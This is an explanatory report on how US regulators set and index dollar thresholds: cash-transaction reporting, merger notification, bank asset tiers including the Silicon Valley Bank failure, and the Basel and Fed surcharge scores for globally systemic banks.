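A U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), would require the Treasury to raise the cash-report threshold to $30,000 within 180 days and then adjust it for consumer prices every five years, rounding to the nearest $500. The bill would also raise a separate $10,000 threshold for cash payments to businesses outside finance, such as car dealers. The Treasury cannot change that second threshold by regulation because Congress wrote it into a statute.

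The bill's sponsor argued that inflation had brought an "incredible" number of common transactions within the rule (Office of Rep. Barry Loudermilk, *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, 2026). The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 30 to 24, according to the vote-tracking site wtfvote.us, and sent it to the full House in March 2026. The Senate's *STREAMLINE Act* (2025), which nine Republicans introduced in October 2025, has the same $30,000 threshold and five-year adjustment as the House bill (ABA Banking Journal, *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*, 2025). Neither bill had become law by September 2026, when the national threshold was still $10,000.

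In 1972 dollars, $30,000 in 2023 is worth about $4,100, so the bills would restore less than half of the threshold's original real value. They would still cut reporting sharply, since GAO found that even a $20,000 threshold would have eliminated 65 percent of the 2023 reports.

The House bill would also order the Treasury to complete its overdue review of whether and how to change the threshold within 360 days. The Treasury would have to raise the threshold about six months before that deadline.

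### A much lower threshold near the border

The Treasury has quickly lowered the threshold in some places. Since 1988 it has been able to order businesses in a chosen area to report smaller transactions, a power Congress created to catch launderers who stayed below $10,000. An order can now last up to 180 days, and the Treasury can renew it. The Treasury's 1989 plan used these orders as a form of designation power: FinCEN would mail them to selected firms and keep them secret, because criminals who learned of an order would go elsewhere.

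In March 2025 FinCEN instead ordered every money services business in 30 ZIP codes in Texas and California, home to more than a million people, to report cash transactions above $200. Novedades y Servicios, a San Diego shop where customers cash paychecks and send money, had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000, but the order covered at least 99 percent of its business. The owner, Esperanza Gomez Escobar, estimated that the forms would take 14 to 17 extra hours a day. In the week the order was in force, the shop lost more than half of the customers she explained it to. A competitor five minutes away by car was outside the area covered by the order.

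A federal court blocked the order in southern California in April 2025, and the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction in July 2026. The majority held that the order was probably a general rule, since it applied to unnamed businesses across a wide area, so FinCEN should have invited public comments first, as the Treasury had done in 1972. The court also found that FinCEN had probably acted unlawfully by ignoring compliance costs. One judge dissented because he thought the shop had not yet proved it would suffer irreparable harm.

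By then FinCEN had raised the border threshold from $200 to $1,000. It made the change in September 2025 and kept the new level when it renewed the order in March 2026. The current version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), runs from September 3, 2026 to March 1, 2027. It covers parts of Texas and New Mexico and exempts businesses protected by court injunctions. FinCEN dropped areas in California and Arizona after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, as the Institute for Justice, which represents Gomez Escobar, noted in *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026). A Texas trade group's separate challenge is still in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi*.

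The Treasury took about a month to cut the threshold by 98 percent in 30 ZIP codes, while a review of the national figure ran years late. It moved quickly partly because it skipped the public comments and cost analysis that might have revealed the effect on small shops.

### Merger notification and its yearly adjustment

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice of mergers above a certain size, then wait, usually 30 days, before completing them. Smaller mergers are exempt from this requirement but can still be illegal, and the authorities have to learn of them in some other way. According to *Stealth Mergers* (2024), the reasoning behind the exemption is that small deals are unlikely to harm competition, so reviewing them would cause expense and delay for little benefit.

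The original threshold for merger filings was $15 million. Consumer prices roughly tripled between 1976 and 2001, making that sum equivalent to about $47 million. In 2000 Congress raised the threshold to $50 million, effective in 2001, which roughly offset the inflation since 1976. It also provided for yearly adjustments from 2005, based on gross national product (GNP), the total income of the country's residents.

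1. The FTC takes GNP for the fiscal year that has just ended and divides it by GNP for the year to September 2003. For the 2026 threshold the result was about 2.68.
2. It multiplies $50 million by that ratio, which gave $133.9 million for 2026.
3. It publishes the new figure in January, and the figure takes effect 30 days after publication.

Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026) reports that the threshold rose 5.93 percent from $126.4 million in 2025. The FTC calculates each adjustment from the original $50 million, so rounding errors do not build up. It applies the same ratio to the Act's other thresholds. For example, a $10 million company-size test has risen to $26.8 million, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* (2026).

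GNP usually grows faster than consumer prices because it also reflects growth in population and output per person. The table shows roughly what the threshold would be under different starting points and series, using 2024 consumer prices and GNP for fiscal year 2025.

| Starting figure | Adjusted by consumer prices | Adjusted by GNP |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million in 1976 | $83 million | $240 million |
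| $50 million in 2003 | $85 million | $134 million (the present law) |

The two consumer-price results are close because the increase in 2000 had already made up for most past inflation. The GNP results differ by more than $100 million because the economy had grown much more than prices between 1976 and 2003, and Congress did not make up for that growth.

Because the threshold is indexed to GNP, the yearly increases leave about the same share of deals exempt if deal values grow in line with the economy. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) links these increases to the fact that the vast majority of deals avoid review, but the one-time jump in 2001 is a better place to look for an effect of raising the threshold.

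### What happened to mergers that no longer needed reporting

In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), Wollmann used that jump as a natural experiment. Deals large enough to report under the old threshold but too small under the new one became exempt almost immediately, while larger deals still had to be reported. Wollmann compared how the two groups changed, a method called difference-in-differences.

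Suppose, with invented numbers, that mergers between competitors rose from 100 to 130 a year in the newly exempt group and from 200 to 220 among larger deals. The number of larger deals rose by 10 percent, so the number of smaller ones might have reached 110 without the exemption. The other 20 would be its estimated effect. The comparison removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general boom in mergers.

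Wollmann found that antitrust investigations of newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, as expected once the authorities stopped receiving notice, while mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. He attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the reduced scrutiny. This means that notification had been deterring some mergers, a benefit that does not show up in counts of blocked mergers. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) explains that blocked mergers are rare because companies usually restructure a deal that the authorities challenge.

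The method has weaknesses. If the 2001 recession led small companies in particular to sell to competitors, the comparison would wrongly count those sales as an effect of the exemption. The larger deals also include some enormous ones, which may be a poor guide to what would have happened among small ones. Wollmann addresses this with further checks in the appendix. The reform also removed a reporting trigger based on the percentage of shares acquired, as *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* points out, so the dollar figure may not account for all of the effect.

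A larger gap is that more mergers between competitors need not mean higher prices. Some mergers cut costs, and companies in the same industry may not compete for the same customers. Stapp (2019) makes the general point in its title, *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*. The study provides good evidence that the threshold changed companies' behavior, but much weaker evidence about how much harm resulted.

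Later research described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog found more acquisitions than expected just below the threshold, which suggests that some buyers arrange the price or terms to escape review. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* (2020) examines kidney dialysis. Patients need treatment several times a week and cannot easily travel far for it, so the purchase of a single clinic can eliminate the only local competitor. In a summary of that work, Wollmann argues that companies complete mergers the authorities would otherwise block, because the deals are too small to report. If so, a deal's value is a poor guide to its effect on a local market, and no single national threshold would fix that.

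### Indexation preserves the starting point

Congress dealt with inflation in the merger filing threshold but left open whether $50 million was the right figure. If that figure was too high in 2001, as Wollmann's results suggest it may have been, the formula has kept it too high relative to the economy. The FTC considers no evidence about mergers in its yearly calculation and cannot use that calculation to correct the starting figure.

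The frozen cash threshold, by contrast, has become stricter every year without anyone deciding that it should. Because this distortion is obvious, the number has stayed in dispute and auditors have examined in detail whether the reports are useful. An indexed threshold attracts less attention because it looks up to date.

That means the House bill puts the steps in the wrong order. Once the Treasury had raised the cash threshold to $30,000 and begun adjusting it for inflation, there would be less pressure to ask whether $30,000 was right. It would be better to finish the review first, use the data on which reports investigators open to choose a threshold and exemptions, and only then start indexing it.

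## Bank asset thresholds: from $50 billion to $250 billion and the move to indexing

In 2018 Congress raised one of the main size thresholds in American bank regulation from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. Five years later Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked the Senate for a higher threshold, collapsed within two days. Since late 2025 regulators have been tying many bank thresholds to inflation or national income, often raising the starting figure at the same time.

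### From one threshold to four categories

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wanted stricter rules for banks whose failure could damage the wider economy. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act directed the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to write "enhanced prudential standards" for bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, with at least $50 billion in assets. According to the Fed, the standards covered capital, liquidity, stress testing and resolution planning. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. Liquidity means having enough cash and easily sold assets to pay people who want their money back. A stress test estimates a bank's losses in an imagined crisis, and a resolution plan explains how to wind the company down if it fails.

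The Fed had little power to change the threshold. If a council of regulators recommended it, the Fed could raise the threshold for some requirements, such as resolution plans, but only Congress could raise it for capital, liquidity and stress tests.

In May 2018, Congress passed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, which raised the general threshold to $250 billion. The act exempted banks below $100 billion from nearly all the enhanced standards. Banks between $100 billion and $250 billion had previously been subject to the full set automatically. Most of the standards now applied to them only if the Fed judged this appropriate for financial stability or for the bank's own soundness.

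In 2019, the Fed used this discretion to sort large banks into four categories. The table lists the main tests for American banks and two of the requirements that vary by category. The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it would lose in a 30-day crisis.

| Category | Banks covered | Liquidity coverage ratio | Fed stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Global systemically important banks, which also face a capital surcharge | Full | Every year |
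| II | $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity | Full | Every year |
| III | $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in nonbank assets, short-term wholesale funding or off-balance-sheet exposure | Full or 85 percent, depending on short-term funding | Every year |
| IV | All others with at least $100 billion in assets | None, or 70 percent for those with $50 billion in short-term wholesale funding | Every two years |

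The alternative tests for Categories II and III apply only to banks with at least $100 billion in assets. They use more direct signs of risk than size, such as short-term wholesale funding, which is money borrowed from other institutions that may refuse to renew the loan in a crisis.

### How much of the increase was catching up

Nominal GDP, the value of the country's output in current prices, grew from about $15.0 trillion in 2010 to $20.7 trillion in 2018. If the $50 billion threshold had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about $69 billion. Adjusting it for consumer prices alone would have raised it to $58 billion. Congress raised it to $250 billion. Nominal GDP growth accounts for $19 billion of that $200 billion increase, so about nine-tenths of the increase was a change of policy.

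Supporters of raising the threshold to $250 billion mostly argued that $50 billion had been too low from the start, because a regional bank that takes deposits and makes loans does not threaten the financial system as a global trading bank does. Some people who favored strict regulation agreed that $50 billion was too low. Daniel Tarullo, then the Fed governor in charge of regulation, suggested in a 2014 speech that $100 billion might be a better threshold. Barney Frank, who co-sponsored the Dodd-Frank Act, also came to think the threshold should be higher, though from 2015 he sat on the board of Signature Bank, which stood to gain from a change.

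Supporters also said that a low threshold was expensive for midsize banks and discouraged them from growing. The American Bankers Association, the industry's main trade group, still makes this case about fixed thresholds in general. Its article *End the static around bank asset thresholds* (Mondres, 2026) argues that banks manage their balance sheets around outdated cutoffs instead of their communities' needs, and that covering too many banks spreads supervisors thin.

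These are reasonable arguments for raising the threshold, but they do not establish how high it should be. Tarullo's figure was less than half the one Congress chose. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of bills, warned in 2018 that the change would make banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets somewhat more likely to fail.

### Silicon Valley Bank's request and its growth

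Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), in California, served technology startups and their investors, and had about $39 billion in assets at the end of 2014. In March 2015 its chief executive, Greg Becker, sent the Senate Banking Committee a statement asking for a higher threshold. He wrote that SVB, like other midsize banks, did not present systemic risk, and that complying with the enhanced standards would divert resources from lending to young companies. SVB's assets passed $50 billion in late 2017, while Congress was working on the new law.

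One bank's statement is poor evidence of why Congress acted, because many regional banks wanted the same change and the bill passed the Senate 67 to 31 with support from both parties. But SVB's later history is a good test of Becker's argument.

SVB's assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, as startups deposited money they had raised from investors during a boom. The bank put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Depositors withdrew about $42 billion the next day and were expected to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, when California's regulator closed the bank. Two days later, federal authorities concluded that SVB's failure posed a systemic risk and declared a systemic risk exception to protect every depositor, including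 those with more than the insured limit of $250,000.

If the $50 billion threshold set in 2010 had been indexed to GDP, it would have been about $71 billion in 2019, and SVB would have clearly exceeded it during 2020. After the 2018 law, SVB instead had to pass $100 billion before any of the Fed's new categories applied to it, and then it entered the least strict one.

Even the lighter Category IV rules took effect slowly for SVB, which entered the category in 2021. It had to submit its first capital plan by April 2022 and follow the liquidity-management rules from the third quarter of that year. Its first Fed stress test would have come in 2024, and any resulting capital requirement that October. Many of these rules measure a bank's assets as an average over four quarters and then add a transition period, so they can lag behind the growth of a bank that triples in size in two years. Changing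 the threshold does not fix this delay, but the Fed could shorten the transition for banks that grow unusually fast.

### What the earlier rules would have required

In its April 2023 review of SVB's failure, the Fed estimated how the bank would have fared if Congress and the regulators had left the earlier rules alone. SVB would have needed a liquidity coverage ratio of at least 100 percent. Its ratio would have been 73 percent in September 2022, about 91 percent in December, and 83 percent in February 2023. It would have been short of easily sold assets by roughly $8 billion in December and about $14 billion in February. The Fed adds that these shortfalls are probably understated, because banks normally keep a margin above the minimum.

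These estimates do not depend on the $50 billion threshold. Under the earlier rules, the full ratio applied to banks with $250 billion in total assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure on their balance sheets. SVB was too small for the first test but had met the second since 2020. Other midsize banks faced only what the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* calls a less stringent version. The Fed's figures suggest that SVB would have passed such a version. At the 70 percent setting now used for some Category IV banks, its ratio was about 102 percent in every month from March 2022 to February 2023.

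Regulators wrote the $10 billion foreign-exposure test and dropped it in 2019. The liquidity shortfall is therefore evidence mainly about their decision, and only indirectly about the threshold Congress changed. The Fed acknowledges that SVB might have held down its foreign exposure to avoid the stricter rules, so the old test might not have applied to the bank.

The earlier rules would also have required SVB to deduct unrealized losses on bonds it might sell. That would have cut its core capital by $1.9 billion at the end of 2022, lowering it from 12.1 to 10.4 percent of risk-weighted assets, still well above the minimum. SVB had about $15 billion more in unrealized losses on bonds it intended to hold to maturity. Those losses exceeded its core capital of $13.7 billion, but neither the old rules nor the new ones required banks to deduct them.

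An extra $14 billion in liquid assets would have covered about a tenth of what depositors withdrew or were about to withdraw in the last two days, so it could not have stopped the run once it began. The better argument for the stricter rules is that they might have exposed the shortage earlier. Under them, SVB would have published its liquidity ratio every quarter and run its own liquidity stress tests every month instead of every quarter. Investors and supervisors might then have seen the shortage in the summer of 2022, when SVB still had time to raise capital. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* concludes that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

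### The case against blaming the threshold

Critics of the review thought it blamed the 2018 law too much. In *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, the American Action Forum, a center-right policy group, accepted the review's criticism of SVB's managers and supervisors. But it objected that the Fed had named the regulatory reform as the next cause instead of inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate increases.

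The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* contains some of the best evidence for the critics. It notes that SVB failed even though the bank was already large enough to face heightened standards. Those standards required SVB to hold enough liquid assets to pass its own stress tests, and it did not. Supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank when it failed. If a bank can fall short of a requirement for months without being forced to comply, making the requirement stricter may achieve little.

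Annual Fed stress tests might not have exposed the problem at Silicon Valley Bank. The Fed's severe scenarios in 2020, 2021 and 2022 combined a recession with very low interest rates, but rising rates hurt the bank. Under the earlier rules, the bank's own tests would have had to cover risks particular to its business, so they would have had a better chance of finding the problem.

The Fed's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, also focused on how supervisors worked. Its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended, among other things, new guidance that would make supervisors assess future risks as well as current financial results.

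But the threshold also affected supervision. The Fed's large-bank supervisors began overseeing SVB only in 2021, after most of its growth. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, supervisors had begun paying more attention to banks' internal liquidity tests because regulators had removed or relaxed the liquidity coverage ratio. The supervisors' 2022 comparison of liquidity across banks did not include SVB. A bank just above a threshold may therefore be new to the supervisors who understand its risks best.

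Poor management and weak supervision were more direct causes of SVB's failure than the rule changes of 2018 and 2019, which made it easier for both to go uncorrected. The failure is therefore good evidence against Becker's claim that midsize banks posed no systemic risk, but weaker evidence that a $50 billion threshold would have saved the bank.

### The FDIC's indexing rule

The FDIC's 2025 rule, which took effect on January 1, 2026, deals mainly with much smaller banks. It changed thresholds that the agency could move without Congress. Banks now need an independent audit under the FDIC's rules once they reach $1 billion in assets, up from $500 million. They must have their internal financial controls assessed once they reach $5 billion, up from $1 billion. The FDIC estimated that the first change would exempt about 780 banks from its audit requirement and the second would exempt more than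 700 from the controls requirement.

From then on, most of the thresholds follow the CPI-W, the consumer price index that the government also uses to adjust Social Security benefits.

1. Every two years the FDIC measures how much the index has risen since the rule took effect. The first adjustment is due on October 1, 2027.
2. It multiplies each original figure by that increase and rounds the result, generally to two significant digits.
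3. If the index rises by more than 8 percent before the two years are up, as it did in the year to August 2022, the FDIC adjusts the thresholds early.

If prices rise 4 percent by the first adjustment, the $5 billion threshold becomes $5.2 billion, while the $1 billion threshold stays at $1 billion after rounding. If prices are 8 percent above the baseline two years later, the thresholds become $5.4 billion and $1.1 billion. Each adjustment starts from the original figures, as with the merger threshold.

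If prices fall, the thresholds stay the same until prices return to their earlier level. One commenter asked the FDIC to reduce the thresholds when prices fall, but the agency declined because deflation is rare and lower thresholds would burden banks that had not changed. The rule has little practical effect, since average US consumer prices have fallen in only one year since 1955. Prices usually keep rising in an ordinary recession, and the thresholds would rise with them.

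The initial increases matter more than the formula. Inflation since 1993 would have taken the $500 million audit threshold to about $1.1 billion, slightly above the new figure. The controls threshold rose by more than inflation. The FDIC had last raised it in 2005, to $1 billion, which inflation would have taken to only about $1.6 billion.

The FDIC instead justified the $5 billion threshold based on coverage. At that level, the controls requirement applies to about 7 percent of banks, roughly the same share as in 1993 and 2005. Those banks hold 89 percent of industry assets, compared with 86 percent after the 2005 change. For the audit threshold, though, the FDIC emphasized that the number of banks covered would stay at about 1,000. Keeping the share constant and keeping the number constant lead to different thresholds because mergers and closures have greatly reduced the number of banks.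 About 600 banks had to meet the controls requirement after the 2005 change, but 7 percent of today's banks is only about 300. Keeping the number constant, as the FDIC did for audits, would have required a controls threshold well below $5 billion.

The size of an inflation adjustment also depends on the base year. In 1979 the FDIC set a $5 million threshold for disclosing loans made to a bank's insiders, after concluding that $10 million was too high for meaningful disclosure. It has now raised the threshold to $10 million to make up for inflation since 1997. Counting from 1979 would have given about $22 million, but the later date was sensible because the FDIC reviewed the threshold in 1997 and decided that $5 million was still right.

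### Prices or the size of the economy

Banks wanted the FDIC to index asset thresholds to nominal GDP because banks tend to grow with the economy. The FDIC calculated that GDP had risen 299 percent over three decades while its price index had risen 111 percent. If the next three decades were the same, a $250 billion threshold would reach about $530 billion under price indexing and almost $1 trillion under GDP indexing.

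The choice depends on why size matters. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor whom Mondres quotes, says a bank's systemic importance depends on its size compared with the US economy. On that view, a threshold for systemic risk should follow GDP. The FDIC replied that many of its rules target banks of a certain size, regardless of the economy's size. A bank that has doubled in real terms has more accounts to audit and more ways to lose money, even if the economy has doubled too.

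Indexing to GDP makes sense for a threshold meant to identify banks whose collapse could harm the whole economy, and indexing to prices makes sense for one meant to identify banks large enough to need an audit. Some banks proposed a similar split, but the FDIC chose a single index for simplicity.

The FDIC also rejected an index of total banking assets, partly because a few very large banks would dominate it. Such an index would also raise the thresholds just as risk increased, because bank assets often grow fastest in a credit boom, when lenders become less careful.

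### Proposals to raise thresholds and then index them

Other proposals go much further than the FDIC's rule. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2025), which supervises national banks, proposed raising the asset threshold for its "heightened standards" from $50 billion to $700 billion. These standards cover how a large bank's board and managers control risk. According to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026), the number of banks covered would fall from 38 to eight.

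In June 2026 the FDIC proposed raising another threshold, the asset size at which insured banks must submit plans for how the agency could handle their failure. The threshold would rise from $50 billion to $100 billion and then follow the CPI-W, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) estimates that the number of covered banks would fall from 48 to 32. The FDIC had expanded these planning requirements after the 2023 bank failures (Freshfields, *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements*, 2026).

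On the same day, the FDIC proposed changing how it calculates deposit-insurance fees. The proposal would raise the asset limit for small banks from $10 billion to $30 billion and increase it with inflation every four years. Seay (2026) reports that 76 banks now classed as large would be reclassified as small.

The table compares these increases with what inflation or economic growth would have justified. The adjusted figures are approximate and run to 2018 in the first row and to 2025 in the others.

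| Threshold and year set | Old figure | New or proposed figure | Old figure adjusted for prices | Old figure adjusted for GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank enhanced standards, 2010 | $50 billion | $250 billion | $58 billion | $69 billion |
| FDIC audits, 1993 | $500 million | $1 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.2 billion |
| FDIC internal controls, 2005 | $1 billion | $5 billion | $1.6 billion | $2.4 billion |
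| FDIC resolution plans, 2012 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $70 billion | $94 billion |
| FDIC insurance fees, 2007 | $10 billion | $30 billion | $16 billion | $21 billion |
| OCC heightened standards, 2014 | $50 billion | $700 billion | $68 billion | $87 billion |

Only the audit threshold rises by no more than inflation. The increase in the resolution-plan threshold is close to GDP growth, and the new threshold would still cover banks the size of the three that failed in 2023, all of which had more than $100 billion in assets. The OCC's threshold for heightened standards is eight times what GDP growth would justify. It is also more than twice the $307 billion in assets that Washington Mutual, the largest US bank ever to fail, had in 2008 (about $460 billion in 2025 prices). There may be other good reasons to reserve the heightened standards for a few giant banks.

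The Fed is also moving towards higher thresholds. In March 2026 it and the other banking agencies proposed capital rules that would index some dollar figures, and by June banks hoped that the triggers for stricter capital rules would follow economic growth, according to *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026). In October the Fed planned to revise its thresholds so that banks would have to be bigger before stricter standards applied, according to *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026).

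On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, testified that the Fed was preparing a separate proposal to update the dollar thresholds in rules it alone controls and to index them every five years. Some of these thresholds have not changed in four decades, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

Congress controls the thresholds written into statutes, including the $250 billion one. In the summer of 2026, the House passed the Main Street Capital Access Act, which the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) supported. The bill had changed substantially since January. The January version tied the thresholds for Categories II, III and IV to nominal GDP, according to a summary by the House Financial Services Committee. By July, the committee's *Section-by-Section* (2026) allowed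 either GDP or consumer prices and described the indexing as applying to the future. The January version would also have raised a separate threshold, which gives small holding companies lighter treatment, from $3 billion to $25 billion, but the July version raises it only to $6 billion.

In September, Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, was preparing her own indexing bill, according to *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026).

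Indexing only from now on would leave out the growth in prices and GDP since 2018. Catching up would raise the $250 billion threshold to about $320 billion using prices or $370 billion using GDP. Mondres wants both a catch-up and future indexing, to preserve the "original policy judgments" behind thresholds. But the original threshold for the enhanced standards was $50 billion, set in 2010. Catching up from 2018 would instead preserve Congress's later decision to raise it to $250 billion, made before SVB failed.

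### Whether indexing loosens the rules

One commenter told the FDIC that adjusting many thresholds together could have a "deregulatory effect" by weakening reporting duties and protections against risk. Others supported the increases but worried that the agency was carrying forward old, possibly arbitrary figures without checking whether they had ever been right. Another asked the FDIC to monitor and report the effects of the increases so that it could correct mistakes. The FDIC answered that its rule preserved the thresholds' real value and that it had considered the purpose of each one.

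An indexed threshold will cover fewer banks over time than a frozen one, but whether that loosens a rule depends on the baseline. Indexing to prices keeps a rule about as strict as before for a bank of a given real size. If the threshold is indexed to GDP, a bank can grow in real terms for decades without reaching it. For rules about audits or internal controls, that is a loosening, even though no one has decided that larger banks have become safer.

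The FDIC will make future adjustments without public comment, since they only apply a formula. This is reasonable for arithmetic, but as with merger filings, the formula cannot correct a badly chosen figure. The agency could keep the automatic adjustments and, after each one, review how many banks each requirement no longer covers and whether those banks' accounts have become less reliable or their failures more frequent. About half of the banks outside the audit requirement get audited anyway, so the FDIC could compare them with the rest.

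## Surcharges on the largest banks: relative scores and periodic review

Bank regulators have applied a relative threshold and a fixed one to the same few banks. Each year they identify global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the world economy, and require them to hold extra capital, called a surcharge. The international method scores a bank by its share of a worldwide total, so the score needs no adjustment for inflation or growth. The United States adds a second method, which uses fixed coefficients based on data from 2012 and 2013. The two methods now give very different results, and American regulators and banks disagree about how to update the second.

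### How the international score works

The method comes from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that agrees on minimum standards for its members to put into national law. The method measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. The Committee's *Global systemically important banks* bases the score on five equally weighted categories.

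| Category | Indicators and their share of the score |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on other countries (10%), liabilities to other countries (10%) |
| Interconnectedness | Assets held with other financial firms, liabilities to them, securities outstanding (6.67% each) |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients (6.67%), payments (6.67%), underwriting (3.33%), trading volume (3.33%) |
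| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets without observable prices, securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) |

The calculation has three steps.

1. For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample of large banks and multiply by 10,000. A bank with 3 percent of the total scores 300.
2. They average the indicators within each category, giving underwriting and trading volume half weight.
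3. They average the five categories and round to a whole number.

The sample consists of the world's 75 largest banks, any others that were G-SIBs the year before, and any that national supervisors add. A bank becomes a G-SIB at a score of 130, or an average share of 1.3 percent. Above that, the score determines the bank's "bucket" and its surcharge, a percentage of its risk-weighted assets (a total that counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones). The table gives the surcharges under American rules, from the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026). Method 1 follows the Basel standard.

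| Score | Surcharge, method 1 | Surcharge, method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 630–729 | 4.5% | 3.5% |

The same 29 banks were G-SIBs in 2025 as in 2024. Bank of America and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved up a bucket, and Deutsche Bank moved down one, according to Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment* (2025).

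Supervisors can also designate a bank that scores below 130 or move a bank to a different bucket, but the Committee expects this to be rare. They must document their reasons, which have to concern the damage the bank's failure would do. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower its requirement than to raise it, and the reverse is true for a foreign supervisor. This makes it harder for governments to favor their own banks or penalize foreign competitors.

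### What a market share leaves out

If every bank in the sample grows by 5 percent, each bank's amount and the total both rise by 5 percent, so the scores stay the same. Unlike the dollar thresholds in earlier sections, the cutoff therefore doesn't bring in more banks through inflation, and the Basel Committee has been able to leave it and the buckets where they were at the end of 2012.

The scores also cannot show a rise in risk across the whole system, because the sample's scores for each indicator always add up to 10,000. If every bank doubled its derivatives, no bank's score would change. A bank's score could even fall as it added derivatives, if its competitors added them faster. A relative threshold for AI models would have the same problem if all the leading models became more dangerous together.

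The Basel rules partly make up for this with a separate "countercyclical" buffer, which national regulators can raise when credit is growing too fast. But regulators have to notice the boom and decide to act, whereas the surcharge follows from a formula. The surcharge is mainly meant to distinguish between banks, and a relative score suits that purpose.

A bank's score can also change because of events outside the bank. It rises if a competitor shrinks. Since supervisors convert all amounts into euros, a stronger dollar increases American banks' share of the total. The Basel Committee acknowledges that even a correction to one bank's data changes every other bank's score.

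### The American method and its fixed coefficients

The Fed wanted banks to be able to predict their surcharges and reduce them through their own decisions, so in 2015 it adopted a second method alongside the Basel one. An American G-SIB calculates both scores and is subject to the higher surcharge.

Method 2 replaces the substitutability category with a measure of short-term wholesale funding. For the other four categories, the bank multiplies its dollar amounts by fixed coefficients. The Fed derived these coefficients from the global totals at the end of 2012 and 2013, so method 2 in effect compares today's banks with the banks of that time.

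To calculate the funding part of its score, the bank weights its short-term wholesale funding by type and maturity, divides the total by its risk-weighted assets, and multiplies the result by 350. A ratio of about 29 percent gives 100 points.

Suppose a bank scores 400 under method 2, of which 100 points come from the funding ratio. For ten years the bank, its competitors and the economy all grow by 5 percent a year. The funding ratio does not change, because both of its parts grow together. The other 300 points grow with the bank's dollar amounts:

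300 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 489

The score is now 589 and the surcharge has risen from 2 to 3 percent, although the bank's market share has not changed. Its risk-weighted assets have grown by 63 percent. If they started at $1 trillion, the capital required by the surcharge rises from $20 billion to about $49 billion, whereas a constant 2 percent would have required about $33 billion.

The next table shows how the result depends on what the Fed does with the coefficients, assuming that inflation accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the 5 percent growth.

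| Treatment of the coefficients | Score after ten years | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 589 | 3.0% |
| Reduced in line with prices | 482 | 2.5% |
| Reduced in line with GDP, or with the global banking total | 400 | 2.0% |

The actual scores have diverged in much the same way, though the two methods moved largely in parallel until the end of 2019. Over the next five years, the combined method 2 scores of the eight American G-SIBs rose by 18 percent while their method 1 scores fell by 3 percent. Method 2 surcharges are now about twice as high as method 1 surcharges on average. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reported in December that six American banks face higher surcharges under the domestic rules.

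### Three-yearly reviews that ended in 2021

A relative score adjusts for growth, but its indicators can still be badly chosen or become outdated. The Basel Committee committed to reviewing the whole method, including the cutoff, every three years.

The Committee had already made one correction in 2013, when it capped the substitutability category at 500 points after finding that the category was having more effect than intended on banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody. It left the category's weight at 20 percent, so the category can add at most 100 points to a bank's score.

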